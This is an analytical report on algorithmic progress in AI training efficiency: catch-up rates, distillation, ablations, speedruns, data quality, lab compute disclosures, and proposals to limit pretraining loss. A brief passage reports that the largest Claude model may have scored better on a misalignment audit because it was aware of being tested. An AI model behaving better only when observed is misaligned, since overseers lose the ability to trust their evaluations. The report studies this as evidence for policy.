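The two disagreed more about reasoning models. Scher saw no reason to treat reasoning differently from any other improvement, just as nobody would leave the transformer out of a history of progress because later models were more likely to use it. The critic replied that training compute used to be a fair proxy for the total cost of a capability, but no longer is, because reasoning moves part of that cost to inference. Scher thought this mattered little for catastrophic risk, because many people who might misuse a model could easily afford to run it. One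 study of AI-written cyberattacks put the cost at about $24 per successful attack. The critic agreed for tasks models could already do, but thought running costs would matter for tasks at the limit of their abilities. Scher's argument seems stronger for a compute threshold, which counts only training. It is weaker if the dangerous task needs thousands of copies of a model working for weeks, because a small group would then lack the chips to run the model it had trained.

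By the end the two were close. The critic agreed that 3× is too low for catch-up progress, and Scher did not defend 60×.

### Two forecasts for September 2026

The exchange produced two forecasts with a date attached. Both concern DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which DeepSeek released on 29 September 2025. It scored 65.9 on the Intelligence Index, and Epoch AI put its training compute at 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The question was how little compute a model scoring 65 would need a year later:

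| Forecaster | Training compute by 29 September 2026 | 80% interval | Implied fall in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher | 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP | 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24 | 20× |
| The critic | 3 × 10^23 FLOP | 6 × 10^22 to 10^24 | 13× |

The index changed too much for anyone to score them as written. Version 4.0 introduced harder tests, and the best models' scores fell from 73 to 50 or below, as VentureBeat reported. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced more of the tests and gave more weight to agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps by itself. By August the highest score of any model was 63, and reaching 65 would have taken a model far more capable than DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp.

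The Epoch Capabilities Index can be used instead. Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp* page lists a score of 144 for the model. Several later models with compute estimates match that score without setting a record. Epoch AI lists DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2 Thinking at 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP and GLM-4.7 at 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP.

The best candidate for a real saving is Qwen 3.5 Flash, which Alibaba released in February 2026. It scores 144.9, with an interval from 141 to 151, and the "A3B" in its full name means it has about 3 billion active parameters. Epoch AI lists no training compute for it. If Alibaba used 36 trillion tokens, as it did for Qwen3, the total would be 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. That would be a sixfold fall in five months, which is already within both forecasts' intervals with seven months left. The model would meet the critic's central forecast only if Alibaba used no more than 17 trillion tokens,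 and Scher's only if it used no more than 11 trillion. The public data therefore don't show which forecast was closer, but they suggest that 3× a year would have been too low if the token guess is roughly right.

### What prices show

The price of using a model gives a partly independent check, because it doesn't require anyone to estimate training compute. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, collected prices from April 2024 onwards and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model used to complete a benchmark. They then fitted

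log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t

where t is the date and the logit is a transformation that stretches out scores close to 0% and 100%. The coefficient β₂ gives the yearly change in price for an unchanged score. On tests of science and mathematics, the price of a given score fell 5× to 10× a year among models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score.

Part of that fall came from cheaper chips and from competition, which cut profit margins. To remove the effect of margins, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at models with published weights, which any company can run and sell access to. After they divided out the fall in hardware prices, a fall of about 3× a year remained, which they attribute to algorithms. The price of reaching the highest band of science scores fell 31× a year, while the price of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7×. For software engineering they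 had just 21 data points, too few to rule out no progress.

Earlier studies tracked the price per token and found much steeper falls, from 9× to 900× a year. Price per token doesn't account for the extra tokens that reasoning models write. Developers can also cut the cost of running a model by using a smaller one and training it for longer than usual. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, a tenfold saving in inference compute requires roughly 10 to 100 times more training compute. Prices can therefore fall while training compute rises.

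Scher took the price data as a small reason to favour rates below 20× to 60×. *Efficiency vs Capability* goes further and treats the price data as agreeing with the pretraining estimates, since both give about 3×. But the two may measure different things. Gundlach and colleagues note that a model's size is roughly proportional to its inference compute and to the square root of its training compute. By that rule, a model that takes a third of the compute to run would take a ninth of the compute to train, so a 3× fall in prices would mean a 9× fall in training compute. The Qwen pair doesn't follow the rule, and its training compute fell less than its inference compute. Active parameters fell 22-fold but training compute only 11-fold, because Alibaba doubled the number of tokens. Prices are good evidence against 60× as a general rate of improvement in algorithms, but they can't be used to tell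 whether the catch-up rate is 3× or 10×.

### Should distilled models count?

Distilled models raise the direct method's estimates of how fast compute requirements fall, because the method doesn't count the compute used to train the teacher model. If a laboratory trains a model with 10^26 FLOP and another developer distils a model that nearly matches it with 10^24 FLOP, the lowest recorded compute for roughly that level of performance falls a hundredfold, although the two runs together used 1.01 × 10^26 FLOP.

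For this reason, Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their main estimate. Scher considers this unprincipled in a study of catch-up, because developers will use existing models to train new ones. Distilled models are also hard to exclude, since developers seldom disclose what they distilled. When Ho and colleagues put the known cases back in, their estimate fell from 6× to about 5× a year. Distillation could still matter, because their estimate follows the most capable models at each date, which have the least to learn from other models.

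Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) tentatively concludes that distillation can cut the compute needed to approach broad frontier ability several-fold, though probably not tenfold. Narrow skills take far less compute to transfer. When DeepSeek trained smaller Qwen models on the outputs of its reasoning model R1, a version with 7 billion parameters scored 92.8% on the mathematics benchmark MATH, against 97.3% for R1 itself, but only 49.1% on graduate-level science questions, against 71.5%. A White House memorandum of April 2026 similarly described models distilled without permission as comparable to the originals only on selected benchmarks. Lebovic's *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (2026) argues that this is no longer always true, citing the cyber capabilities of the Chinese model GLM-5.1. A dangerous skill may well be narrow, so a low average score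 is only limited evidence that a distilled model is safe.

Whether to count distilled models depends on what a government wants to prevent. If a dangerous model already exists and others can query it or download its weights, Scher is right to include distillation in the rate. A laboratory can slow other developers by restricting access, but since January 2026 the best downloadable models have trailed the best closed ones by only about four months on average, according to Epoch AI. If no one has yet trained the dangerous model, and a treaty keeps it that way, developers have no such model to distill. Counting distilled models would then lead a government to underestimate how long the treaty will last.

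Both situations would arise under a halt agreed today. Nobody can recall the weights that developers have already published, so followers could keep distilling from those models at the faster rate until they matched them. Beyond that level, followers would have to find improvements themselves. The closest evidence for how fast they would progress is Ho and colleagues' estimate of 6× a year, which may be too high because many of the models behind it probably learned from text written by other models.

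## Controlled experiments and training races

Released models differ in many ways at once, so neither statistical fits nor records of low compute can show which improvements saved the compute. Researchers can find this out with experiments called ablations. They train a small model with modern methods, train another with one component changed back to its older form, and compare how much compute each needs to reach the same loss.

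### Undoing one improvement at a time

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (November 2025), Hans Gundlach, Alex Fogelson and colleagues at MIT used ablations to look for the sources of the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues had extrapolated from past language models. They tested a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, about a hundred-thousandth as many as Llama 3 has. The target was a loss of 5.3, roughly equivalent to guessing the next token from 200 equally likely options.

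| Newer component | Its job | Compute efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each layer's main step instead of after it | keeps training stable | 1.87× |
| AdamW instead of stochastic gradient descent | decides how far to move each parameter | 1.87× |
| Rotary position encoding | marks the order of the tokens | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU activation | shapes the output of each layer | 1.17× |
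| Cosine learning-rate schedule | shrinks the steps as training goes on | under 1.05× |

These gains overlap. The MIT team also built a 2017-style transformer without four of the newer components. If the separate gains multiplied, the modern version would need 3.43 times less compute than this one, but it needed only 1.33 times less. The team compares this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run far worse than it did in a Model T. Removing a single part therefore tends to exaggerate what that part contributes. Multiplying published gains would exaggerate the total further, because papers that introduce an improvement report larger gains for it than later comparisons do.

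The team then compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, the kind of network that dominated language modelling before 2017. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward, while a transformer processes a passage's tokens in parallel. The transformer reached the target loss with about 10^15 FLOP, which an H100 at peak speed can perform in a second, and the LSTM needed 6.3 times more. After the team added estimates from the literature for advances they had not tested, such as mixture-of-experts designs, the total was still below 100×, leaving at least a factor of 220 unexplained.

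### Gains that grow with the training run

The missing factor appeared when the team trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes, with between about 10^13 and 10^18 FLOP. The transformer's gain over the LSTM was 6.3× at 10^15 FLOP and 26× at 3 × 10^16. In a revision later in 2026, the team fitted each kind of network with the formula

L = 1.9 + A / C^α

where L is the loss, C is training compute and 1.9 is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. The exponent α is 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the 2017-style transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Setting the losses equal shows that the modern transformer's gain over the LSTM grows in proportion to C^(0.093/0.067 − 1), which is a 2.4-fold rise for every tenfold increase in compute. The two transformers have almost the same exponent, so the improvements that separate them help about equally at every scale.

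The original paper extended these lines to 2 × 10^23 FLOP, which the team took as the compute frontier of 2025, and arrived at a total gain of 21,400×. (Their frontier is a trend line through many notable models. Llama 3's training run was 190 times bigger.)

Besides the transformer, the switch to Chinchilla scaling is the only change in the analysis that depends strongly on scale. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on a larger model. Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues found that model and dataset should grow at similar rates, a rule named after Chinchilla, the model they trained with it. The MIT team calculated the effect of this switch from Hoffmann's loss formula and did not test it by experiment. The calculated gain is about 1.2× at 10^20 FLOP, 3.7× at 1.3 × 10^22 and 18× at 10^24. On a logarithmic scale, which lets multiplied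 gains be added, the two scale-dependent changes make up 91% of the total gain at the 2025 frontier.

### One invention that looks like many

A steeper scaling line can make a growing budget look like a stream of inventions. Suppose that a new method needs ten times less compute than the old one for a run of 10^20 FLOP, and that this gain doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. A laboratory adopts the method once, invents nothing more, and raises its budget tenfold every two years:

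| Year | Laboratory's budget | What the old method would need | Gain over the old method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^20 FLOP | 10^21 FLOP | 10× |
| 2 | 10^21 FLOP | 2 × 10^22 FLOP | 20× |
| 4 | 10^22 FLOP | 4 × 10^23 FLOP | 40× |
| 6 | 10^23 FLOP | 8 × 10^24 FLOP | 80× |

Efficiency improves by 1.4× a year for six years relative to the old method, but not at all relative to the method in use since year 0. A second laboratory whose budget stays at 10^20 FLOP gets its tenfold gain in the first year and nothing afterwards.

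The MIT team found the same pattern in their own results. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers improves by 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but by 0% compared with ordinary transformers. Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (February 2026), uses a similar example to argue that the eight-month halving time from the statistical fits is mostly an artefact of the method.

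Small training runs have therefore gained much less than large ones. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) compares the 21,400× gain for a developer whose compute grew with the frontier to a 155× gain for one who stayed at 10^18 FLOP. At 10^16 FLOP, the MIT team put the gain at perhaps 20×, less than the 32× that Moore's law would deliver through better chips in ten years.

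These runs are very small, however. One H100 at 40% utilisation performs 10^18 FLOP in about 40 minutes. A group with a few dozen chips and enough time could reach 10^23 FLOP, where the extrapolated gain is enormous. The more serious limit for such a group is that everyone already uses transformers and Chinchilla scaling, so adopting them can't further reduce the compute it needs.

### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

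Anson Ho's review for Epoch AI objects that the paper extrapolates its trends by five orders of magnitude, from experiments below 10^18 FLOP to a frontier of about 10^23. The gap is wider for the LSTMs, whose largest runs used less than 10^17 FLOP. Whether an improvement depends on scale may itself change at larger scales, and nobody has trained a large LSTM to check. Ho also points out that the experiments leave out post-training and that the paper takes its estimate of the effect of better data from the literature.

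The revised paper shows how uncertain its large estimates are. For 2023 compute levels, the estimated total gain fell from 6,930× in the first version to 3,360×. Changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, gives a total anywhere from 485× to 35,860×. The team concedes that few researchers have tried to tune LSTMs for large runs, and better tuning might narrow the gap. All the experiments used passages of only 128 tokens, so they miss most of the benefit of methods designed for long texts.

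Scale may matter more than the paper estimates. The team counted mixture-of-experts designs as a constant 2× gain, but Forethought cites two later studies that found larger gains, which grow with compute. One estimated 7× at 10^22 FLOP and the other 20× at 10^20. The direction of the result therefore seems secure, but the 20,000× figure could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

### What a small laboratory could have discovered

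Scale also affects who can find an improvement. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, a 2025 University of Chicago study, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues sorted well-known advances into compute-independent ones, which help at every scale, and compute-dependent ones, which do little for small models or even make them worse. They classed the transformer, mixture-of-experts designs and sparse attention (which links each token to only some of the earlier ones) as compute-dependent. They classed layer normalisation, rotary position encoding and FlashAttention (a faster way to carry out the transformer's central calculation) as compute-independent.

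The team then tested some of these advances on a scaled-down GPT-2. The three compute-independent advances together gave a gain of about 3.5×. Part of this gain may be in running time rather than the amount of arithmetic, since FlashAttention speeds up a calculation without removing any FLOP from it. The compute-dependent advances made the smallest models worse and had roughly no net effect on the larger ones. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson 2025), written by a member of the team, estimates that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the historical gain and concludes that access to large amounts of compute gives a laboratory a big advantage in research.

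Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies whether AI could speed up its own development, objected that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. Josephson replied that experiments at leading laboratories are "small" only by comparison with their final runs and may use dozens or hundreds of H100s.

The study's figures for the transformer support Davidson. In the 2017 paper that introduced it, the base transformer used 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP to match a rival translation system that had used 7.7 × 10^19, a gain of over 20×. A single H100 can now do that run in a little over two hours, so an amateur with today's hardware could have noticed the transformer's advantage. By contrast, the calculated gain from Chinchilla scaling is only 1.2× at 10^20 FLOP (about nine hours on eight H100s), which would be easy to miss. A shortage of chips therefore delays some discoveries much more than others, although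 the label "compute-dependent" covers both kinds.

### Racing to train GPT-2

Since 2024, volunteers have competed in public to train a small language model as fast as possible. They started from a program by Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, that trained a model the size of the smallest GPT-2. In the main race, the NanoGPT speedrun, entrants must use eight H100s to train a model to a loss of 3.28 on held-out text from FineWeb, a public collection of web pages. The model may have at most about 124 million active parameters.

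| Date | Training time |
|---|---|
| 2024, starting point | 45 minutes |
| January 2025 | 3 minutes |
| Autumn 2025 | 2 minutes 20 seconds |
| February 2026 | 95.2 seconds |
| June 2026 | 77.3 seconds |

The early record times come from *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. AI systems have set some of the later records. *Aster* (2026) describes one that cut the record from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds, mostly by avoiding repeated calculations and fetching data from memory more efficiently. According to Wang (2026), the company Recursive used AI to cut the record from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds in June 2026. Overall, training became 35 times faster in about two years.

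Further progress can take a lot of searching. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes how two AI coding agents spent two weeks on a version of the race that allows changes mainly to the optimiser and its settings. They used about 10,000 training runs and 14,000 chip-hours to cut the number of training steps from the human record of 2,990 to 2,930, a saving of 2%. Regulators would usually count only the final run as training compute.

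Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026) uses the race to estimate algorithmic progress. The race preserves every winning program in full, which makes it a much cleaner source than most published models. With the help of AI tools, Gundlach estimated the FLOP behind each record and found that almost all of the speed-up came from doing less arithmetic. Getting more arithmetic per second from the same chips contributed only about 1.1×, partly because the starting program was already well optimised.

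The yearly rate depends on how many years the race's 30-fold gain is spread over. Gundlach uses the seven years from 2019 to 2026, because the contestants started from a recipe close to GPT-2's and many of their early gains came from applying techniques that others had already found. This gives 1.6× a year with data and model size held fixed, compared with more than 5× a year over the two years of the race. The MIT experiments imply a yearly rate close to 1.6× for runs of 10^18 FLOP between 2012 and 2023.

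The experiments and the race agree less than they appear to. For 2019 to 2023, the years both cover, the experiments predict a gain of 2.85× and the race implies 6.77×. Gundlach suspects that the contestants tuned their programs to the benchmark and that the experiments missed some innovations. Still, the race's improvements also worked on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, with only slightly smaller gains. Small developers seem to get these improvements in full.

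A second race, nanochat, also by Karpathy, avoids some of the tuning. A model must beat GPT-2's score on 22 tests of knowledge and reasoning, and organisers accept a change only if it works across several model sizes. Karpathy reported in January 2026, in a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, that training a model to beat GPT-2's score took three hours on eight H100s and cost about $73. OpenAI's original training run cost about $43,000 in 2019, so the cost fell about 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5× a year.

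Much of that saving came from cheaper chips. The nanochat run used about 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP, assuming 40% utilisation. GPT-2's training compute is uncertain because OpenAI never published how many passes training made through the data. Ten passes would take about 10^21 FLOP and twenty about 2 × 10^21. Training compute therefore fell by a factor of roughly 27 to 55, or 1.6× to 1.8× a year, including the effect of better data.

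### Five kinds of progress

Byrnes splits the 600-fold fall in cost differently, attributing 6× to cheaper hardware, 5× to better learning algorithms, 2.5× to more efficient use of the chips and 8× to better data. These are guesses, which Byrnes describes as a plausibility check from someone who has never trained a language model. They fit the FLOP estimate, since the factors for algorithms and data multiply to 40×.

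To make these guesses, Byrnes divides progress into five kinds. The first is improvement in the core learning algorithm, such as a better architecture or optimiser. Byrnes thinks this has probably brought less than a 10× gain since 2018, or about 30% a year, excluding the transformer itself. The second is methods that make long texts practical, which Byrnes considers important but can't quantify. The third is optimisation for particular hardware, which takes constant work and is limited because a chip can't exceed 100% utilisation. The fourth is better data, including text written by experts or generated by stronger models. The fifth is changes such as reinforcement learning and long reasoning, which let models do new things and are hard to express as efficiency gains.

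The third kind does not belong in a count of FLOP, and a single yearly rate makes least sense for the fifth. If Byrnes is right about the first kind, a developer who already has a good transformer should expect only slow savings from the algorithm itself, and large reductions in training compute would have to come mainly from data.

### The case for data

Comparing old and new models makes this plausible. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If efficiency improved 10× a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient. Ho finds a gain that large hard to believe from the designs alone, because they don't look different enough.

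Beren Millidge made the fullest case for the importance of data in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), drawing on experience in the field but no new measurements. Qwen3 performs far better than Llama 2, despite having nearly the same architecture and training set-up. Millidge attributes this almost entirely to a larger dataset that is much closer to the tasks models are tested on. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and question-and-answer text. Spending on data also supports the argument. Two data suppliers, Scale AI and Surge AI, each earn about $1 billion a year, mostly from AI laboratories as far as Millidge can tell.

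Ho thinks the strongest part of the argument concerns synthetic data and distillation, which can cut a model's training compute many times over. Data could also explain why models improved in a year when training compute hardly grew, something scale-dependent algorithms can't easily do. But some studies tried to exclude distilled models and still found fast progress, so Ho doubts that data accounts for all of it.

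Millidge proposed training old and new recipes on old and new datasets to see which change helps more. Patel and Han (2026), in *pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran a test of this kind. They took one public model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained combinations of them with up to 10^19 FLOP, and scored the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Switching from the 2019 dataset to the 2025 one multiplied compute efficiency by 12, while switching recipes over the same period multiplied it by 3.7.

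Again the gains overlap. Multiplied together, the separate gains would come to 44×, but when Patel and Han changed both at once, they measured 1.57× a year, or about 15× over the six years. The results also depend on the test. Models trained on the Pile, a varied collection that includes legal opinions, patents and computer code, did worse than those trained on the older OpenWebText, probably because such material helps little with multiple-choice questions in everyday English. On a programming test, the Pile models might have done better.

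Gains credited to "better data" can also come from how the data is used. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on many repetitions of a small dataset, and Karpathy later matched the smallest version's score on a test of everyday reasoning with about a tenth of the tokens. Gundlach thinks most of that tenfold saving came from having more text and repeating it less, and that the quality of the text accounts for 2× to 4×. Including the full tenfold saving in the speedrun's gains raises the rate from 1.6× to about 2.2× a year.

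All of these experiments used small models, and filtering may help those most. Large models have enough capacity to absorb low-quality text, and strict filtering leaves a large training run short of text. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, a study cited by Forethought, found that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. If so, developers with few chips gain most from the improvements that are easiest to obtain, because anyone can download the filtered datasets. Gains from filtering are limited, though, because most of the datasets that Patel and Han tested are selections from the same archive of web pages. Once a developer has picked out the best pages, further gains must come from new text, written by people or by stronger models.

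## What AI laboratories have disclosed

The controlled experiments use less than a millionth of the compute of a training run like Llama 3's. Only the developers have direct records of frontier training, and they have mostly kept them secret. OpenAI and Anthropic published some of theirs in November and December 2026.

### Early figures from Anthropic and DeepSeek

In January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that algorithmic progress was running at about 4× a year. He started from the 1.7× a year that Hernandez and Brown had found for image classifiers, and thought progress had probably sped up a lot since. The essay gives no calculation for the 4×. That figure may also include some hardware improvement, because Amodei listed better hardware among the things the 1.7× had left out. The essay discusses reinforcement learning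 separately, as a new way to improve models.

DeepSeek had published unusually detailed figures for its V3 model a month earlier. V3 has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which implies 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek also reported 2.66 million chip-hours of pretraining on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Running at peak 16-bit speed for that long, the chips would perform 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The first figure is 34% of the second, which is an ordinary utilisation rate, so the two sets of figures are consistent.

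DeepSeek estimated that V3's full training run cost $5.6 million, assuming a price of $2 per chip-hour. It said this excluded earlier research and experiments with designs, algorithms and data. It later said that turning V3 into its reasoning model R1 cost another $294,000, about 5% of V3's training cost.

Amodei argued that V3 was roughly on trend. If efficiency improves 4× a year, matching the American models of a year earlier should cost a quarter as much. V3 was also somewhat weaker than those models, so Amodei allowed another factor of two, which would make an eightfold saving normal. V3 used almost 12 times less training compute than Llama 3, which Meta had released five months earlier. As with the catch-up estimates, the size of the saving depends on which earlier model is used for comparison.

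### Frontier models under 10^26 FLOP

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Many took considerably less. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, McCandlish added that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Claude and that much of the recent gain in capability came from better algorithms. He later clarified that the totals include reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026).

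Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has been the main source of the growth in capabilities over the past few years. Kaplan thinks that as AI makes research more productive, a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10^26 FLOP, even if it did nothing to slow its own research.

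A comparison with Llama 3 supports Kaplan's account of the past. Meta trained Llama 3 with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP in 2024, so a Claude model below the 10^26 FLOP threshold used at most 2.6 times as much compute. That is a small increase for two years of improvement, and better methods and data must account for most of the improvement that the extra compute does not explain.

The disclosure also affects the statistical estimates, which depend on outsiders' figures for training compute. If those figures are too high mainly for recent models, the estimates understate how fast the compute needed has been falling. An error of the same factor in every year wouldn't change the estimated rate.

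Vladimir Nesov, who regularly estimates the compute behind frontier models, had guessed from prices and likely profit margins that Anthropic's Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. In a reply to backslashN, Nesov cut the estimated chip time from 50,000 H100s' worth to 25,000.

Nesov also pointed out that "most" allows exceptions. The strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have taken more than 10^26 FLOP to train, and so may Opus 5.5. The frontier-advancing models below that threshold could be earlier ones, such as Opus 4.8. As an example, Nesov supposed that the first Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that methods developed since then save a factor of three. Matching it would still take 10^26 FLOP, and matching the later Fable 5.2 would take more.

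Anthropic gave no total for any individual model, so outsiders cannot check Nesov's guess or calculate a yearly rate from the disclosure. A run just under 10^26 FLOP is also a very large project, requiring 29,000 H100s for 100 days at 40% utilisation and about 40 megawatts of power. McCandlish, who has no access to competitors' data, believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than they do. If so, other developers would need more compute for the same result.

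A newcomer would also need compute for more than the final training run. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need large amounts of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. The 10^26 figure leaves out the experiments and, as far as Anthropic has specified, the compute for generating synthetic data. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other work besides the final training of released models. A newcomer could skip more of this work if the methods leak or if it can get the data from someone else's model. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report how they allocate compute, which would help outsiders estimate how much goes to work outside the final run.

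### Loss curves from OpenAI and Anthropic

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models going back to GPT-3.5. Companies guard these figures closely because competitors can use them to judge how good a company's pretraining is. Kaplan responded by publishing the same figures for Anthropic's models.

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains loss, also called log-perplexity, with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester gives the model the first three words and takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigns to "chocolate". The loss is the average of this value over every token in a test text. GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−0.904), or 40%, for the correct token, and GPT-6.2 Astra's loss of 0.761 corresponds to 47%.

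OpenAI measures loss on code from its own codebase that it keeps out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, fits the data with two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Loss fell by 0.022 a year before that date and by 0.156 a year after it, about seven times faster. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on both companies' data, gives METR's range for the speedup as roughly four to ten times. An unreleased OpenAI model from November, which METR left out of the fit, had already reached a loss of 0.732.

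Part of the acceleration may come from a backlog of research. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem in early 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research along with much more compute. gw cites OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition. An analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* fits this account. It reports that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. If gw is right, the trend line understates the pace of research before 2026 and overstates it afterward.

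The measurement may also distort the curve. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a concern that OpenAI did not correct for a change in how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so an uncorrected change would hide some of the earlier progress. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI used only a small amount of test text.

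Anthropic's curve bends much less. According to 机器之心, loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, or 0.020 a year. Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model, has a loss of 0.237, and an unreleased model from November reached 0.225. From Mythos Preview to that unreleased model, loss fell by 0.043 a year, about twice the earlier rate. This slightly overstates the speedup, because Anthropic had Mythos Preview internally before April. The two companies' losses cannot be compared with each other, because each company used its own test text.

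Neither curve shows how quickly the compute needed is falling. Loss depends on effective compute, which combines better methods with bigger runs, and neither company published training FLOP alongside loss. Raschka wished for exactly that chart. Even the change in effective compute is uncertain, because it depends on the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. Take a scaling law of the kind the MIT team fitted,

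L = E + A / C^0.1

where E is that remaining loss. The table converts the fall from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra into effective compute for three guesses at E:

| Assumed remaining loss E | Implied rise in effective compute |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6× |
| 0.3 | 15× |
| 0.5 | 79× |

The exponent of 0.1 is also a guess. The same fall in loss can therefore represent a modest improvement or a very large one, and equal falls represent larger gains as the loss approaches its floor.

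### What pretraining loss misses

Loss describes a model before reinforcement learning, so it misses whatever that stage adds. Kaplan compared loss with Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
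| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the index score rose by 22 points with almost no change in loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but a much lower score. In 2026, the loss of OpenAI's models fell several times faster than before, but their index scores did not accelerate to match.

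This weakens the case for Pachocki's proposal to use loss as a limit on AI development. Under it, developers would agree on a level of loss and not go below it until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Pachocki argued that loss captures broad ability in one number, that it doesn't top out as benchmarks do, and that developers can measure it before the riskier stage of reinforcement learning begins. Kaplan replied that such a limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3.

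Kaplan also thinks a limit would be easy to evade. Customers don't pay for low pretraining loss, so a developer could let it rise, for example by changing the training objective, at almost no commercial cost. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme case of a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it assigns zero probability to any text containing that letter. Auditors would notice this, but they might miss subtler versions.

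Kaplan's third objection is that developers under such a limit would apply more reinforcement learning to weaker pretrained models, which may be less safe. Results from four Claude models that went through the same post-training give this some support. Anthropic's automated audit scored misaligned behaviour at 3.19 for the smallest model and 2.67 for the largest, where lower is better. But the largest also showed the most awareness of being tested, so it may have behaved better only because it was being observed. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add measures of the finished model.

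Larsen and colleagues still favour a limit on loss as one part of a wider agreement. They worry most that companies would keep finding better algorithms without using them. If these improvements were stolen or leaked, other developers would suddenly need much less compute.

### Whether AI is speeding up the research

Both companies now use AI for much of their research, so future algorithmic progress could be faster than past rates suggest. The most thorough outside study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), whose researchers had extensive access to Anthropic's internal evidence. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the main result, which is that Anthropic's capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (interval 1.3× to 3×), and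 that AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR wrote that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

A rival explanation is that Anthropic was late to adopt reinforcement learning. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* notes that OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that few people credited AI assistance at the time. Anthropic's scores did not speed up until late 2025, when they did so by a similar factor. Each company accelerated once, as one would expect if both adopted the same technique at different times. On that reading, the doubling came from a change of method and gives no reason to expect further acceleration from AI assistance.

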